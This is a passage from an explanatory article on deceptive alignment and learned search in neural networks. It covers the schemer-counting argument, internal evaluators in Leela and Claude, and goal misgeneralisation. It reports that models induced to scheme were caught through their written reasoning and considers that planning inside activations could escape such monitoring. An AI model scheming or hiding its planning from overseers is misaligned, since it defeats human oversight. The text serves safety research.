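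Hubinger replied that this comparison rests on a mathematical mistake. Steven Byrnes explained the objection in a later exchange, after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025. A simple solution leaves much of a network's specification free, so there are more versions of it than of a complicated one. Counted properly, the versions favour networks that generalise, so the comparison does not refute the argument about schemers.

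Byrnes also limited the argument to systems that can already plan far ahead and deceive effectively, and agreed that it provides negligible evidence if such scheming isn't a realistic possibility. In the same exchange, another participant described an agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right end of a game level. The agent learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of training rounds fixed this, although countless other strategies would also have fit the new data.

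Locating an evaluator in one network could show whether that network has an objective that researchers can find and edit. It would not settle this dispute, which is about the kinds of goal that training tends to produce.

### Local scores and lasting aims

If Claude does score "rabbit" against "habit" before writing its line, the score would concern one word in one poem and would have no use once the line was finished. It would not meet the first condition for deceptive alignment, because it does not extend to anything that happens after the weights change. Even an excellent evaluator of chess positions in Leela would not meet the second condition, because Leela's input contains no information about its training.

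A lasting goal would need a score that applies to many kinds of situations and to outcomes beyond the current game or text. The preference direction in Gemma-3-27B is much broader than a score for rhymes. But it reversed when the model played an evil character, so it seems to reflect the model's current role more than a fixed aim of the model's own.

A system can also behave consistently without any evaluator. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent that maximises button presses would behave exactly like one that maximises light, and so would a third agent that has only learned to press the button whenever it sees one. If someone connected the lamp to a lever instead, the third agent would keep pressing the button, while an agent that searched for ways to get light might find the lever.

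A network without an internal evaluator could still be harmful. A large collection of learned rules could handle many obstacles and keep steering towards the same bad result. Such a network would probably be less able than one with an evaluator to invent a new method when its usual ones failed, though how much less depends on how general its rules are.

### What the experimenters conclude about safety

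Jenner judged the chess results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Safety researchers are interested in learned search mainly because it could reveal a compact representation of a network's objective, but he had never expected to find one in Leela. He told Filan that the work's effect on reducing existential risk was "probably not that amazing". Chess is an unusually clean setting, and he suspects that planning inside a language model looks quite different.

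He does see potential value in a general method for telling whether a model plans internally, and in a way to locate the planning so that researchers could examine or alter that part of the model first. He thinks similar work on language models would be much harder, but closer to what matters for safety.

Hanna and Ameisen are mainly concerned about planning that a model does not write down. Researchers have induced models to scheme in experiments and caught them by reading their written reasoning. A model that could plan well inside its activations might scheme without leaving such a record. Hanna and Ameisen call the planning abilities of Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters "nascent", but recommend monitoring these abilities as models grow.

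Such monitoring would be difficult. Models seem to learn planning separately for each kind of task, so finding no planning in one task is little reassurance about another. A hidden goal might also influence many answers without producing a single word that researchers could trace back to it. Hanna and Ameisen suggest tracing the causes of broader actions instead, such as a refusal or a particular suggestion. Researchers would first need to find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the action. They would also need to train transcoders, which do not yet exist for most large open models.
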